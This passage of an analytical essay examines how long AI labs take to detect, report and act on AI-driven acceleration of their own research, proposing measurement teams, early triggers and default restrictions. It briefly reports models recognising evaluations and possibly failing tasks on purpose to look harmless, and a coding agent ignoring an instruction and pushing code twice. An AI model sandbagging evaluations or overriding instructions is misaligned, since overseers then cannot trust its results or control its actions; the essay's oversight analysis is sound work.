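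If the pace jumps to *m* times the old rate and stays there, a total delay of *L* months lets through this many months of old-rate progress:

progress = *m* × *L*

If research speeds up to twice its old pace and the lab's leaders learn of it six months later, the lab will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in twelve months. It would have made six months' worth anyway, so the speed-up accounts for the other six.

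If leaders learned six months late that progress had doubled in speed, their models would already have made twelve months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's index used to rise by 15.5 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Epoch AI's index, which resembles Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. So the leaders would have missed roughly as much improvement as there was between the launch of Claude Code and Opus 4.8.

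A constant pace is a kind assumption, because better models may speed research up further. If the speed-up itself doubles every *d* months, the pace after *t* months is *m* × 2^(*t*/*d*), and adding it up over the whole delay gives

progress = *m* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*d*) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Take *m* = 2, *d* = 4 and *L* = 6. The lab starts at 2x, reaches 4x after four months and about 5.7x after six, so it averages about 3.5x and makes about 21 months of old-rate progress. Doubling every four months is a severe case. Anthropic seems to have taken about a year to go from 1x to 2x, and if its speed-up kept doubling every twelve months, the same delay would let through about 14 months.

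Leaders can also use the formulas in reverse, to calculate how long a delay they can tolerate. If they think their safety work can absorb a year of progress at the old rate without anyone checking whether to continue, a steady 2x speedup gives them six months to find out and act. A steady 5x speedup gives them less than two and a half months, and one that starts at 2x and doubles every four months gives them about four.

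### Why a sharper change is no safer

Even a very dangerous acceleration may not be obvious right away. By the detection formula, a 10x speed-up stands out from the noise in under a month, compared with four months for a 2x one, but the lab is also moving five times as fast while the analysts wait.

| Speed-up | Months to detect | Old-rate progress by then | Old-rate progress with five further months of delay |
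|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.0 | 8.0 months | 18 months |
| 3x | 2.5 | 7.6 months | 23 months |
| 5x | 1.6 | 8.0 months | 33 months |
| 10x | 0.9 | 9.3 months | 59 months |

The lab makes about the same amount of progress before detection whatever the size of the speed-up, because the wait shrinks almost in proportion. The estimate of 9.3 months of progress for a 10x speed-up is optimistic, since the lab would make 20 months of progress if it had to wait two months for the two models needed to show a trend.

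The last column adds three months for an improvement to reach a finished model, one for reporting and one for the decision. These delays shrink little, if at all, when the lab moves faster. Agents might cut the time it takes to prepare a training run, but the chips still need weeks to carry it out, and a chief executive still needs about as long to decide. With those months included, a 10x speed-up produces almost five years of progress at the old rate before anyone orders a halt. So a lab that worries about sharp accelerations would gain more from shortening the fixed delays than from better statistics.

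### Short, middle and long delays

Nobody has measured all three delays at one lab, so any total mixes evidence with guesses.

| Delay, in months | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 (assumed) | 7 (calculated from assumed inputs) | 9 (evidence) |
| Reporting | 0.25 (assumed) | 1 (some evidence) | 1 (some evidence) |
| Decision | 0.25 (evidence from break-ins only) | 1 (assumed) | 3 (evidence) |
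| **Total** | 2.5 | 9 | 13 |
| Old-rate progress at a constant 2x | 5 | 18 | 26 |
| Old-rate progress at 2x, doubling every 12 months | 5 | 24 | 39 |

The short column describes a lab that tracks algorithmic efficiency on small models to detect a speed-up, and sees one within two months. An analyst tells the chief executive within a week, and the chief executive acts a week later. No lab has publicly shown that it can detect a speed-up this quickly, and labs have acted that fast only after break-ins.

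In the middle column, detection takes the four months that the formula gives for a doubling, plus three for an improvement to reach a finished model. The month for reporting has some support. METR dates the models it considered in its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report to 15 July, and Anthropic published the report on 14 August, going by the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Executives probably saw drafts earlier. The month for the decision is a guess.

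The long column shows Anthropic's own history. Its index bends in October 2025. Anthropic had the July models nine months later, and a month after that it published the report whose private version gave a speed-up just below 2x. On 10 November 2026, almost three months after the report, it announced that it had met its threshold. At METR's estimate of 1.9x, Anthropic made as much progress in those thirteen months as it would have made in about 25 months at the old rate.

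The split between the three delays is debatable. Anthropic had already calculated a figure of 1.9x in April, next to one of 4.3x, so one could say that detection took six months and everything else took seven. The total is the same either way, and it may be too short, because it ends with Anthropic's announcement that it had met a threshold rather than with an order to halt research.

On the other hand, thirteen months is too harsh an estimate if the pace rose gradually. If it climbed evenly from 1x in mid-October 2025 and averaged 1.9x over the following year, it would have passed 2x in early May 2026, about six months before Anthropic's announcement. In those six months, the lab would have made as much progress as it would have made in about 16 months at the old rate. A critic would count from when the pace first began to rise and a defender from when it reached 2x, and the public data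 can't settle which of them is closer to right.

### Reasons to think leaders would know

By August, Anthropic's leaders privately estimated a speedup close to 2x and allowed for more. The people who could order a halt therefore had roughly the right number about three months before METR published its own. They were not taken by surprise, since they had arranged METR's study months ahead.

They also said so in public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR was still in the middle of its work then, and published its findings 54 days later.

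OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had issued his warning six days earlier in an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

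Pachocki's argument also suggests that leaders might not need to measure the pace at all. He expects progress to depend more and more on confidence in monitoring, because the reasoning that models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. A lab that took this seriously would slow down when it could no longer check its models, whether research was running at 1.5x or 4x. That is a sensible rule, but someone still has to notice that the checks have stopped working, and Anthropic took about eleven months to notice that one of its filters wasn't running.

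A forecast can give even earlier warning. In September Anthropic published the share of its research that Claude leads, and Benjamin Todd extrapolated it. According to Zvi, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that something near full automation was plausible by the end of that year. If leaders act on such a forecast, the detection delay can shrink to zero, or become negative if they act before the change. The forecast has the same weaknesses as the index it extrapolates, but its dates were specific enough for a board to ask what the company planned to have in place by mid-2027.

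### Reasons to doubt it

Every quick reaction that labs can cite followed a concrete event, but a gradual speedup doesn't produce one. Each day in the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic's research went about as fast as it had the day before.

Leaders could also know that research has sped up and carry on anyway. Pachocki himself says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it treats more powerful AI as the remedy for the dangers of powerful AI. The reasoning isn't foolish, but a leader who accepts it can learn that research has doubled in speed and decide to train the next model sooner.

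Even an attentive leader could have asked the wrong question. In February 2026, about four months after the bend in Anthropic's index, the company was still mainly asking its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

### What forecasters expected

Early evidence of a speed-up is weak, and people interpret weak evidence in light of what they already believe. Suppose a jump in the index is four times as likely if the pace has doubled as if it hasn't changed. A leader who put the chance of a doubling at 50% before the jump should raise it to 80%, while one who started at 10% should raise it only to 31%. The second leader may well decide, reasonably, to wait for another model.

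Several well-informed forecasters gave low estimates at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey that asked how likely it was that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The other rows come from Zvi's account of the METR assessment.

| Forecast | What it said | What had happened by October 2026 |
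|---|---|---|
| Experts, August 2025 | 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 | About 1.9x on Anthropic's index, with years still to run |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), August 2025 | 8% chance of the same | The same |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 1.15x to 1.3x for the year | About 1.9x |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | A 2x speed-up some months later than it came | About 2x, ahead of the scenario |

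The first two forecasts could still prove well judged, and they covered the whole field rather than one company. Greenblatt's forecast was clearly too low if METR is right. The scenario that many people thought extreme was too slow on this point.

Outside forecasters revised their predictions about a year after the trend sped up. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published new predictions in response to METR's report. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that most of these revisions should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly describing their own pace.

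### If the alarm had been false

Some economists and analysts think the loop between better models and faster research is too weak to run away. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI alone can keep speeding progress up, without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

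They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on Epoch AI's index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

The past two years fall short of that. Over the 16 index points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, the gain Anthropic's staff reported rose from roughly nothing to 4x, which is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high. The autumn polls also give roughly 9% a point, if the reported gain went from 6x to 12x in three months while the index climbed about seven points.

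The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 15% is less than twice 9%. Much of the difference could come from how far one trusts the staff's figure of a 4x gain. If their true gain was 1.4x, the loop would have to be about seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range.

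Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that would push the result the other way, with algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the required gain would drop from 15% per point to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. They also expect the gain per point to be rising.

A feedback loop can be too weak to cause an explosion and still double the pace of progress. At 9% against 15%, each improvement leads to about 0.6 of a further one, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on. Adding these to the original improvement gives a total of 2.5, so progress would eventually be about that many times as fast as it would be without feedback. The sceptics could therefore be right to doubt an explosion while Anthropic was right that it had met its threshold.

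In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looked at how agents perform at work, using OpenAI's internal task horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the company's agents complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, it grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark tests had predicted. This is a serious objection to using benchmark trends to forecast real research. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because agents that succeed half the time can still save researchers a lot of work. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies.

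Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a related argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

A false alarm is possible even on METR's own figures. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. If 1.4x is the better figure, Anthropic made about 18 months of progress at the old rate, not 25, in the thirteen months to November, and a halt in 2026 on the grounds that the pace had doubled would have been a mistake.

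The formula for delays also gives the size of that mistake. A lab that stops for three months when the pace is 1.4x loses about four months of progress at the old rate. If it carries on for those three months and the pace is really 2x and doubling every four months, it allows about eight months of such progress. The lab can make up the lost four months later, unless a competitor uses the pause to take the lead.

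## Organizational designs that shorten the delay

In the middle estimate, a lab takes nine months to act on a doubled pace, including seven months to detect it. Faster reporting and decisions could save at most two months in that case. But they cost much less than better measurement, and they would have mattered more at Anthropic, where about three months passed between a private estimate of nearly 2x and the announcement that the company had met its threshold. Labs may do more in private than this table shows.

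| Design | Delay it cuts | What labs have made public |
|---|---|---|
| The same private research tasks for every internal model | Detection | Partly in use: Anthropic scores unreleased models on its index and gives each new Claude the same code-speeding test |
| Control tasks done without AI | Detection | No lab has announced any |
| Surveys with unchanged wording | Detection | Anthropic polls staff repeatedly but hasn't published its wording |
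| A measurement team outside the research line | Reporting | Anthropic has staff who measure acceleration and has given a METR team employee-like access; no lab has described a team of its own that can open every project |
| A monthly estimate with its range, sent to the chief executive and the board | Reporting | No lab has described one |
| Deadlines for reporting a change of pace | Reporting | None; laws set deadlines for safety incidents |
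| Triggers agreed beforehand | Decision | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds, but none has published an earlier trigger that allows for its own delay |
| Restriction by default | Decision | Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait |

### Finding out sooner

#### The same tasks for every model

A lab could collect perhaps 200 tasks from its own past research, such as finding the bug that ruined a training run or predicting which of two experiments worked. It would keep the tasks secret and out of the training data. Software would test every new checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during or after training) on these tasks as soon as it appeared, so nobody would first have to decide that a model was worth testing.

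Much of the benefit comes from testing models before release, since unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7x to 1.9x. Testing halfway through a three-month training run could save several more weeks. But a halfway score is only a forecast of the final score, and the lab has to learn from earlier runs how the two relate.

Running the test takes little agent time. If agents get eight hours for each task, 200 tasks take 1,600 agent-hours. At the rate OpenAI reported for August, agents in a research organisation of 1,000 people run for 24,800 hours per working day, so testing one checkpoint would use about 6% of a day's total. Writing the tasks and timing skilled people on them takes more work, but the lab does that only once. Chan and colleagues point out that where a human baseline already exists, comparing an AI system with it adds very little cost.

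A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress, as most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had by February 2026. The lab could replace a quarter of the tasks every six months and run the new ones on its last few models as well as the next one, so that scores stay comparable. Statisticians do something similar with a price index when a product is no longer sold. The lab would have to keep its old models in working order, and each replacement would add a little error to the comparison.

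Scores also depend on the software around the model, so giving agents better tools between two tests raises the score even if the model is no better. Running each model with both the original tools and the best current ones would separate the two effects. Models that recognise the test are harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly do this and change their behaviour, and a model could fail research tasks on purpose to look harmless. The lab would have to compare the test results with what the same model achieves in daily work.

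#### Work done without AI

Control tasks would show how much time agents save. Each month the lab would draw some jobs at random from its project tracker and ask researchers to do them without AI. The draw should happen after people have entered their jobs, because developers in METR's second trial held back jobs they didn't want to do by hand, which made the results less reliable.

If the times for such jobs typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, which is one unit on a natural-log scale, then with 40 jobs done with AI and 40 without, the standard error of the measured gain is √(2/40), or about 0.22 on that scale. A measured gain of 2x would then have a range of roughly 1.3x to 3.1x. For a comparison between two quarters, the standard error grows to about 0.32. A doubling is 0.69 on the same scale, so 40 control jobs a quarter would be barely enough to detect that the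 gain had doubled since the previous quarter.

If a job takes one day with AI and three without, the 40 control jobs take 80 extra researcher-days a quarter. A lab with 500 researchers has about 30,000 researcher-days in a quarter, so the control jobs use about 0.3% of its research time. That is small for the lab but annoying for the researchers assigned the jobs, and some will refuse.

Control tasks measure productivity, so they can't show by themselves that models are improving faster. Their best use is probably to correct the surveys. If staff report a 12x gain and the control tasks show 3x, leaders know the survey answers are about four times too high and can check twice a year whether that factor has changed.

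Researchers also lose skills they don't use. A researcher who hasn't debugged by hand for a year will be slower at it than she was in 2024, which will make the agents look better than they are. The lab should therefore also keep the raw times for tasks done without AI. If those times lengthen from year to year, its researchers are losing the skills they need to check the agents' work.

#### The same question again

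A monthly survey that asks the same 100 people one question about the value of their work takes each person five minutes, or about eight hours of staff time a month. The fixes METR recommended for Anthropic's survey would also apply to this one, and after making them, the lab should keep the wording the same.

METR asked technical workers identically worded questions about three dates. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. These figures are a recollection, a current judgement and a prediction, so they don't make a trend. But a lab that asked about the previous year in every survey could compare people's recollections with their original answers. If staff answered 2x in March 2026 and a year later put the March 2026 gain at 1.5x, their standard for judging it would have changed, and the lab could correct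 for that.

METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, perhaps because they had the findings about overestimation in mind. A lab's figures could fall in the same way after a memo about overconfidence, even if the work itself had sped up. Logging such events next to the survey results would help leaders interpret a drop, though they couldn't tell how much of it those events had caused.

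### Telling the people in charge

#### A team that can open every project

In the earlier example, five teams each gained 15% and the lab doubled its pace without any manager noticing. Somebody has to be able to see all five teams' gains. Judging by the amount of work in METR's study of Anthropic, about six people would be enough. They would report to the officer responsible for the safety policy or to a committee of the board, and the head of research would have no say over their pay.

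The team would also need a list of training runs that doesn't depend on people choosing to report them. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, could automatically list every run above a certain size. A promising model without a score would then show up as an empty cell in the table.

The main drawback is weaker secrecy, because six people would know every team's best method. Labs are instead restricting access for security reasons. Anthropic has begun requiring staff to train and run especially sensitive models on clusters with tightly limited access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). As fewer researchers can see all of a lab's work, the lab has a greater need for a team that can, but such a team also becomes harder to justify to the security staff.

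Banks have tried something similar on a much larger scale. In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many large banks couldn't quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower failed, because each division and subsidiary kept its own records. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators from many countries agree on standards, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239). Eleven of its 14 principles apply to the banks. They make the board responsible for risk data and call for complete, current figures and faster reports in a crisis.

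The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply with the principles. In November 2023 the committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all of them, and that no single principle was fully in place at all 31.

These banks had ten years, a written standard and regulators who checked on them. Part of their trouble was old, incompatible computer systems, which are less of a problem for a lab. A lab has perhaps a few dozen large training runs to track instead of millions of loans, and a first table with each model's date, computing power and score might take a week. But the committee also found that boards and senior managers hadn't given the work enough attention, and a young company could just as easily make the same mistake. A lab that planned a complete system for all its research data would probably still be building it when the pace of research doubled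 again.

#### A monthly letter

The team should send its estimate to the chief executive and the directors at the same time and in the same words. The chief executive could add a comment but not edit the text. Directors now wait about six weeks on average for news because the board meets quarterly, and a monthly letter would cut the wait to about two weeks. If the pace of research has doubled, the lab makes as much progress in the month saved as it used to make in two.

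The letter's content matters as much as its frequency. METR's figure of 1.9x, with an interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, implies a chance of about 40% that Anthropic had already passed the 2x threshold, if the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a log scale. A director would probably react differently to "40%" than to "1.9x", which looks like a pace just below the threshold. The letter should therefore give the probability that the pace is above each trigger, along with the range and any disagreement inside the team.

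Directors may stop reading closely after ten similar letters. Lawyers may also object, because Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November and a monthly written estimate could become evidence in a lawsuit over what the company knew. This legal risk gives the company a reason to keep the letters vague, and may be the largest obstacle to this design at a listed lab.

#### Deadlines in hours

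American nuclear power plants must report trouble within hours. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.72, the operator contacts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock.

| Deadline | Examples of what the operator must report |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant has declared an emergency |
| Four hours | The plant has begun a shutdown that its safety limits require, or the automatic protection system has shut down a running reactor |
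| Eight hours | Staff have found a main safety barrier seriously degraded, or an ambulance has taken a contaminated worker to hospital |

A written report follows within 60 days for many of these events. The operator doesn't need to know the cause when making the first call, and it can withdraw the notice if later analysis shows that the event didn't qualify. The commission publishes the notices with the times of the event and the call, so anyone can work out how long the operator took to call.

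A lab could copy most of this. A researcher who saw a score above an agreed level would have one working day to tell the measurement team, which would then have three more to tell the chief executive and the board, whether or not it had an explanation. Requiring reports within hours would be excessive. If research is moving at twice its old pace, cutting the reporting delay from a month to a week reduces the progress made before leaders hear by about a month and a half of work at the old pace, while cutting it from a week to four hours reduces it by less than half a month.

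The right to withdraw a notice is probably the most useful part to copy. The managers in the *Columbia* case had no low-risk way to raise a concern that might turn out to be nothing. If a lab expected its staff to withdraw half of their notices, a manager would risk little by sending one.

A reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices something to report. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and rust particles had been clogging air filters inside the building. The reporting rule couldn't help until somebody looked under the deposits on the lid. A lab probably takes much longer to notice that research has sped up than to report it, so it needs scheduled checks as well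 as reporting deadlines.

### Deciding before the news arrives

#### How early a trigger has to be

The companies' thresholds mark a pace that they consider dangerous. If research is still accelerating, a lab that starts to act at that pace will be well past it when the halt takes effect. It needs a trigger that comes earlier, and the formula for one is short. If the speed-up is *m* when the trigger is met and doubles every *d* months, then after a total delay of *L* months it is *m* × 2^(*L*/*d*). Setting this equal to *M*, the speed-up that the lab considers unsafe, gives

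trigger = *M* × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

For *M* = 4, *d* = 4 and *L* = 6, the trigger is 4 × 2^(−1.5), or about 1.4x, so a lab that can't safely handle four times its old pace would have to act when it was going only about 40% faster.

| Total delay | Trigger if the speed-up doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 2.6x | 3.5x |
| 6 months | 1.4x | 2.8x |
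| 9 months | 0.8x | 2.4x |
| 13 months | 0.4x | 1.9x |

A trigger below 1x means the lab would have had to act before research sped up at all, so it could not act in time by measuring the pace. It would have to shorten its delay or watch something that changes earlier, such as the automation level.

The last row uses the delay from Anthropic's history. With a slow doubling time of twelve months and an unsafe pace of 4x, the trigger is 1.9x, which is METR's estimate for October 2026. Nobody has published a value for *M*, and Anthropic may believe it can handle more than 4x. But unless it has shortened its delay since the summer, it would need an *M* well above 4x to justify waiting.

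The formula treats the delay as fixed, but a small speed-up takes longer to detect than a large one. With the same assumptions as before about scatter and the number of models, a steady 1.4x speed-up would take about 7.4 months to stand out on a capability index, which is longer than the six months assumed for the whole delay. A lab that accepted one standard error as enough would need about 4.7 months. So an early trigger has to rely on faster measures, such as algorithmic efficiency, or on weaker evidence, which brings more false alarms.

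#### A trigger needs a response

Agreeing on a trigger saves little time if nobody has agreed on what to do once it is met. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced that it had met its threshold. Its policy did contain plans for that point, such as a state called "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. This would get later warnings to leaders sooner, but it doesn't slow research.

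The policy also lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is an honest position for a company with competitors, but it left the largest decision, whether to slow down alone, open after the trigger had been met.

IFP gives a good reason to settle such things early. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI research comes from different predictions about how much it could speed up. People who disagree about that may still agree on what to do if the pace passes a certain point, since the sceptics don't expect it to happen. Once it has happened, one side would have to give up a great deal to make the same agreement.

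#### Restriction by default

Reactor licences also contain defaults. If one of a plant's emergency diesel generators breaks down, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operator has six hours to take the reactor off power. The burden is on the operator to show that the generator works, so nobody has to prove that the plant is dangerous.

Under a comparable rule, a lab would start a new frontier training run only if the latest estimate of the pace were less than six weeks old and below the trigger. Missing data would then delay the run, whereas they went unnoticed when Anthropic's biological filter was switched off for eleven months. A slow measurement team could leave expensive chips idle, which would give leaders a strong reason to staff the team properly.

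Anthropic has moved towards such a default. According to Mynavi News, it is voluntarily trialling a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make the next generation more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for security and safety research once it has judged internal use safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls the trial a first step towards a speed limit. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after large jumps in capability and to let an agency extend it.

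Similarly, Anthropic plans to postpone its pre-training run again if it considers its security and safety improvements insufficient in January, according to Mynavi News.

A two-week wait is long enough to run a fixed set of tasks, but it covers only a quarter of the two months that reporting and deciding take in the middle estimate. A 60-day wait would cover about all of it. Waiting also slows the feedback from one model to the next. If a new model normally takes eight weeks to help produce its successor, a two-week wait stretches the cycle to ten. A speed-up that would have doubled every four months might then double every five, and the trigger for a six-month delay would rise from 1.4x to 1.7x. With a 60-day wait, the trigger would rise to about 2.4x. These figures assume that all the feedback comes through new models, but some of it surely comes from better use of old ones.

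The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the wait means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research, which is exempt, and what counts as capabilities research. An experiment on supervising stronger models could easily count as either.

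The post cites one piece of outside evidence for the delay. Anthropic's share-offering document of 26 October, in which a false statement would carry legal risk, had already mentioned postponing a training run "for more than a month". The post also compares the 14-day wait to the written rules its author gives his coding agents. One agent ignored an instruction in capital letters and pushed code twice. A lab could enforce its rule with software by blocking access to a new model for every project without a safety label, logging each use, and letting its embedded evaluators check the labels.

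### What false alarms cost

A lab that checks its pace often will sometimes see an acceleration that isn't there. Under the usual rule of two standard errors, a single check falsely shows a speedup about 2.3% of the time. With 52 independent weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.977^52, or about 70%, and the expected number is 1.2. If each false alarm stopped research for three months, the lab would soon abandon the system.

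Weekly checks of a capability index are far from independent, though, because the index changes only when the lab scores a new model. With one new model a month, there are twelve new results a year, which lowers the chance to at most 24%. Each estimate also uses several months of models, so neighbouring estimates share most of their data. If each estimate covered four months, only three a year would have no data in common, and the chance for three is 7%. The true figure is between 7% and 24%.

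A stricter standard would also reduce false alarms. At three standard errors, 52 independent checks a year give a false alarm in about 7% of years, but a real doubling takes 5.3 months to stand out instead of four. Combining different measures works better. Many nuclear reactors shut down automatically when two of four sensors detect a problem, so one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one. A lab could track its index, its algorithmic efficiency and its fixed research tasks, and sound the alarm when any two pass the limit. The false-alarm rate per check would fall from 2.3% to about 0.16%, or 8% a year for independent weekly checks. If each measure has an 84% chance of catching a real change, at least two of the three will catch it 93% of the time.

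The calculation assumes that errors in the three measures are independent. If all three use the same baseline period and progress in that period was unusually slow, they will all be too high.

Confirmation runs can test for simpler mistakes. The lab repeats the measurement with new tasks or a second copy of the model, which takes days and catches a broken scoring script or a lucky result, but not a wrong baseline. The lab should also limit how long confirmation may take, because waiting for more confirmation is an easy way to put off a decision.

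The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what follows it, so the response should grow with the evidence:

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| One measure is above the trigger by one standard error | Repeat the test and brief the chief executive within a week | A few days of the team's time |
| Two of three measures are above it by two standard errors | Start no new frontier run; use the newest model only for safety work | Some weeks of delay |
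| Other tests confirm the result and the pace is still rising | Halt research on capabilities until the safety case is ready | Months, and possibly the lead |

A 70% chance of a false alarm every year is harmless in the first row and ruinous in the last.

On 20 July, in response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused, and over the next two and a half weeks most of the chips used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safeguards, according to OpenAI. The company could act quickly because it restricted particular systems instead of debating a general halt.

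However, most of the computing power freed by the August restrictions on Astra went to experiments on other models. If a lab responds to a faster pace by restricting its newest model, its researchers may speed up work on the second newest. So each step in the table should also specify which work gets the freed computing power. OpenAI itself argues that the debate over pace should cover how best to use computing power freed by new controls.

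### When people have a reason to shade the numbers

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. An extreme example comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which wanted new patients to see a doctor within 14 days and based managers' bonuses and pay rises partly on waiting times. In 2014 its inspector general looked at 226 patients in Phoenix. According to the official data, they had waited 24 days on average for a first primary-care appointment, but the actual average was 115 days. At least 1,700 other veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

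A measure that can stop research gives people a reason to make progress look slower. Without falsifying a score, a team could leave a strong model one training step short of "finished" or argue that a surprising result came from an unusually large run. If the trigger were 1.4x and estimates were as far apart as METR's 1.1x and 2.9x, an executive who wanted to continue could also find a respectable method that put the lab below the trigger.

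The lab can remove much of this freedom by fixing the method before the data arrive. The measurement team would write down which models count, which baseline to use and how to combine the results, then apply that method every month. It could also publish other estimates, but only the official one would count for the trigger. Embedded evaluators could rerun the calculation. Several measures are also harder to game than one, because training a model less thoroughly may lower its index score but won't change how much computing the new method saves.

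Choosing the method in advance protects against picking one to suit the result. The method may still be bad, and the team will sometimes learn something in March that shows the method it chose in January was a poor one.

Leaders can also argue against acting on a result that was reported accurately. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted reactors with a high risk of cracks in the vessel lid to inspect for them by the end of the year. They had drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but its owner argued for more time, and the commission let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Workers found the hole in the lid about three weeks later. The plant had run for the extra weeks without an accident. Such compromises usually end that way, so people keep making them.

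A lab could let its chief executive override a trigger but require a written explanation to the board within a few days. The explanation would have to name the assumption the chief executive thinks is wrong and the result that would change their mind. When the next monthly letter arrives, directors could check whether that result had appeared.

A lab can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic reworded its threshold in April 2026, a month after staff had reported a 4x productivity gain, and narrowed it again in July. Both changes had sensible reasons, but they made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was approaching it. A lab could avoid suspicion about its motives by letting stricter wording take effect immediately and looser wording only after six months. It would sometimes have to keep a badly written rule for those six months, but the chief executive could still use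 the written override if the rule stopped useful research.
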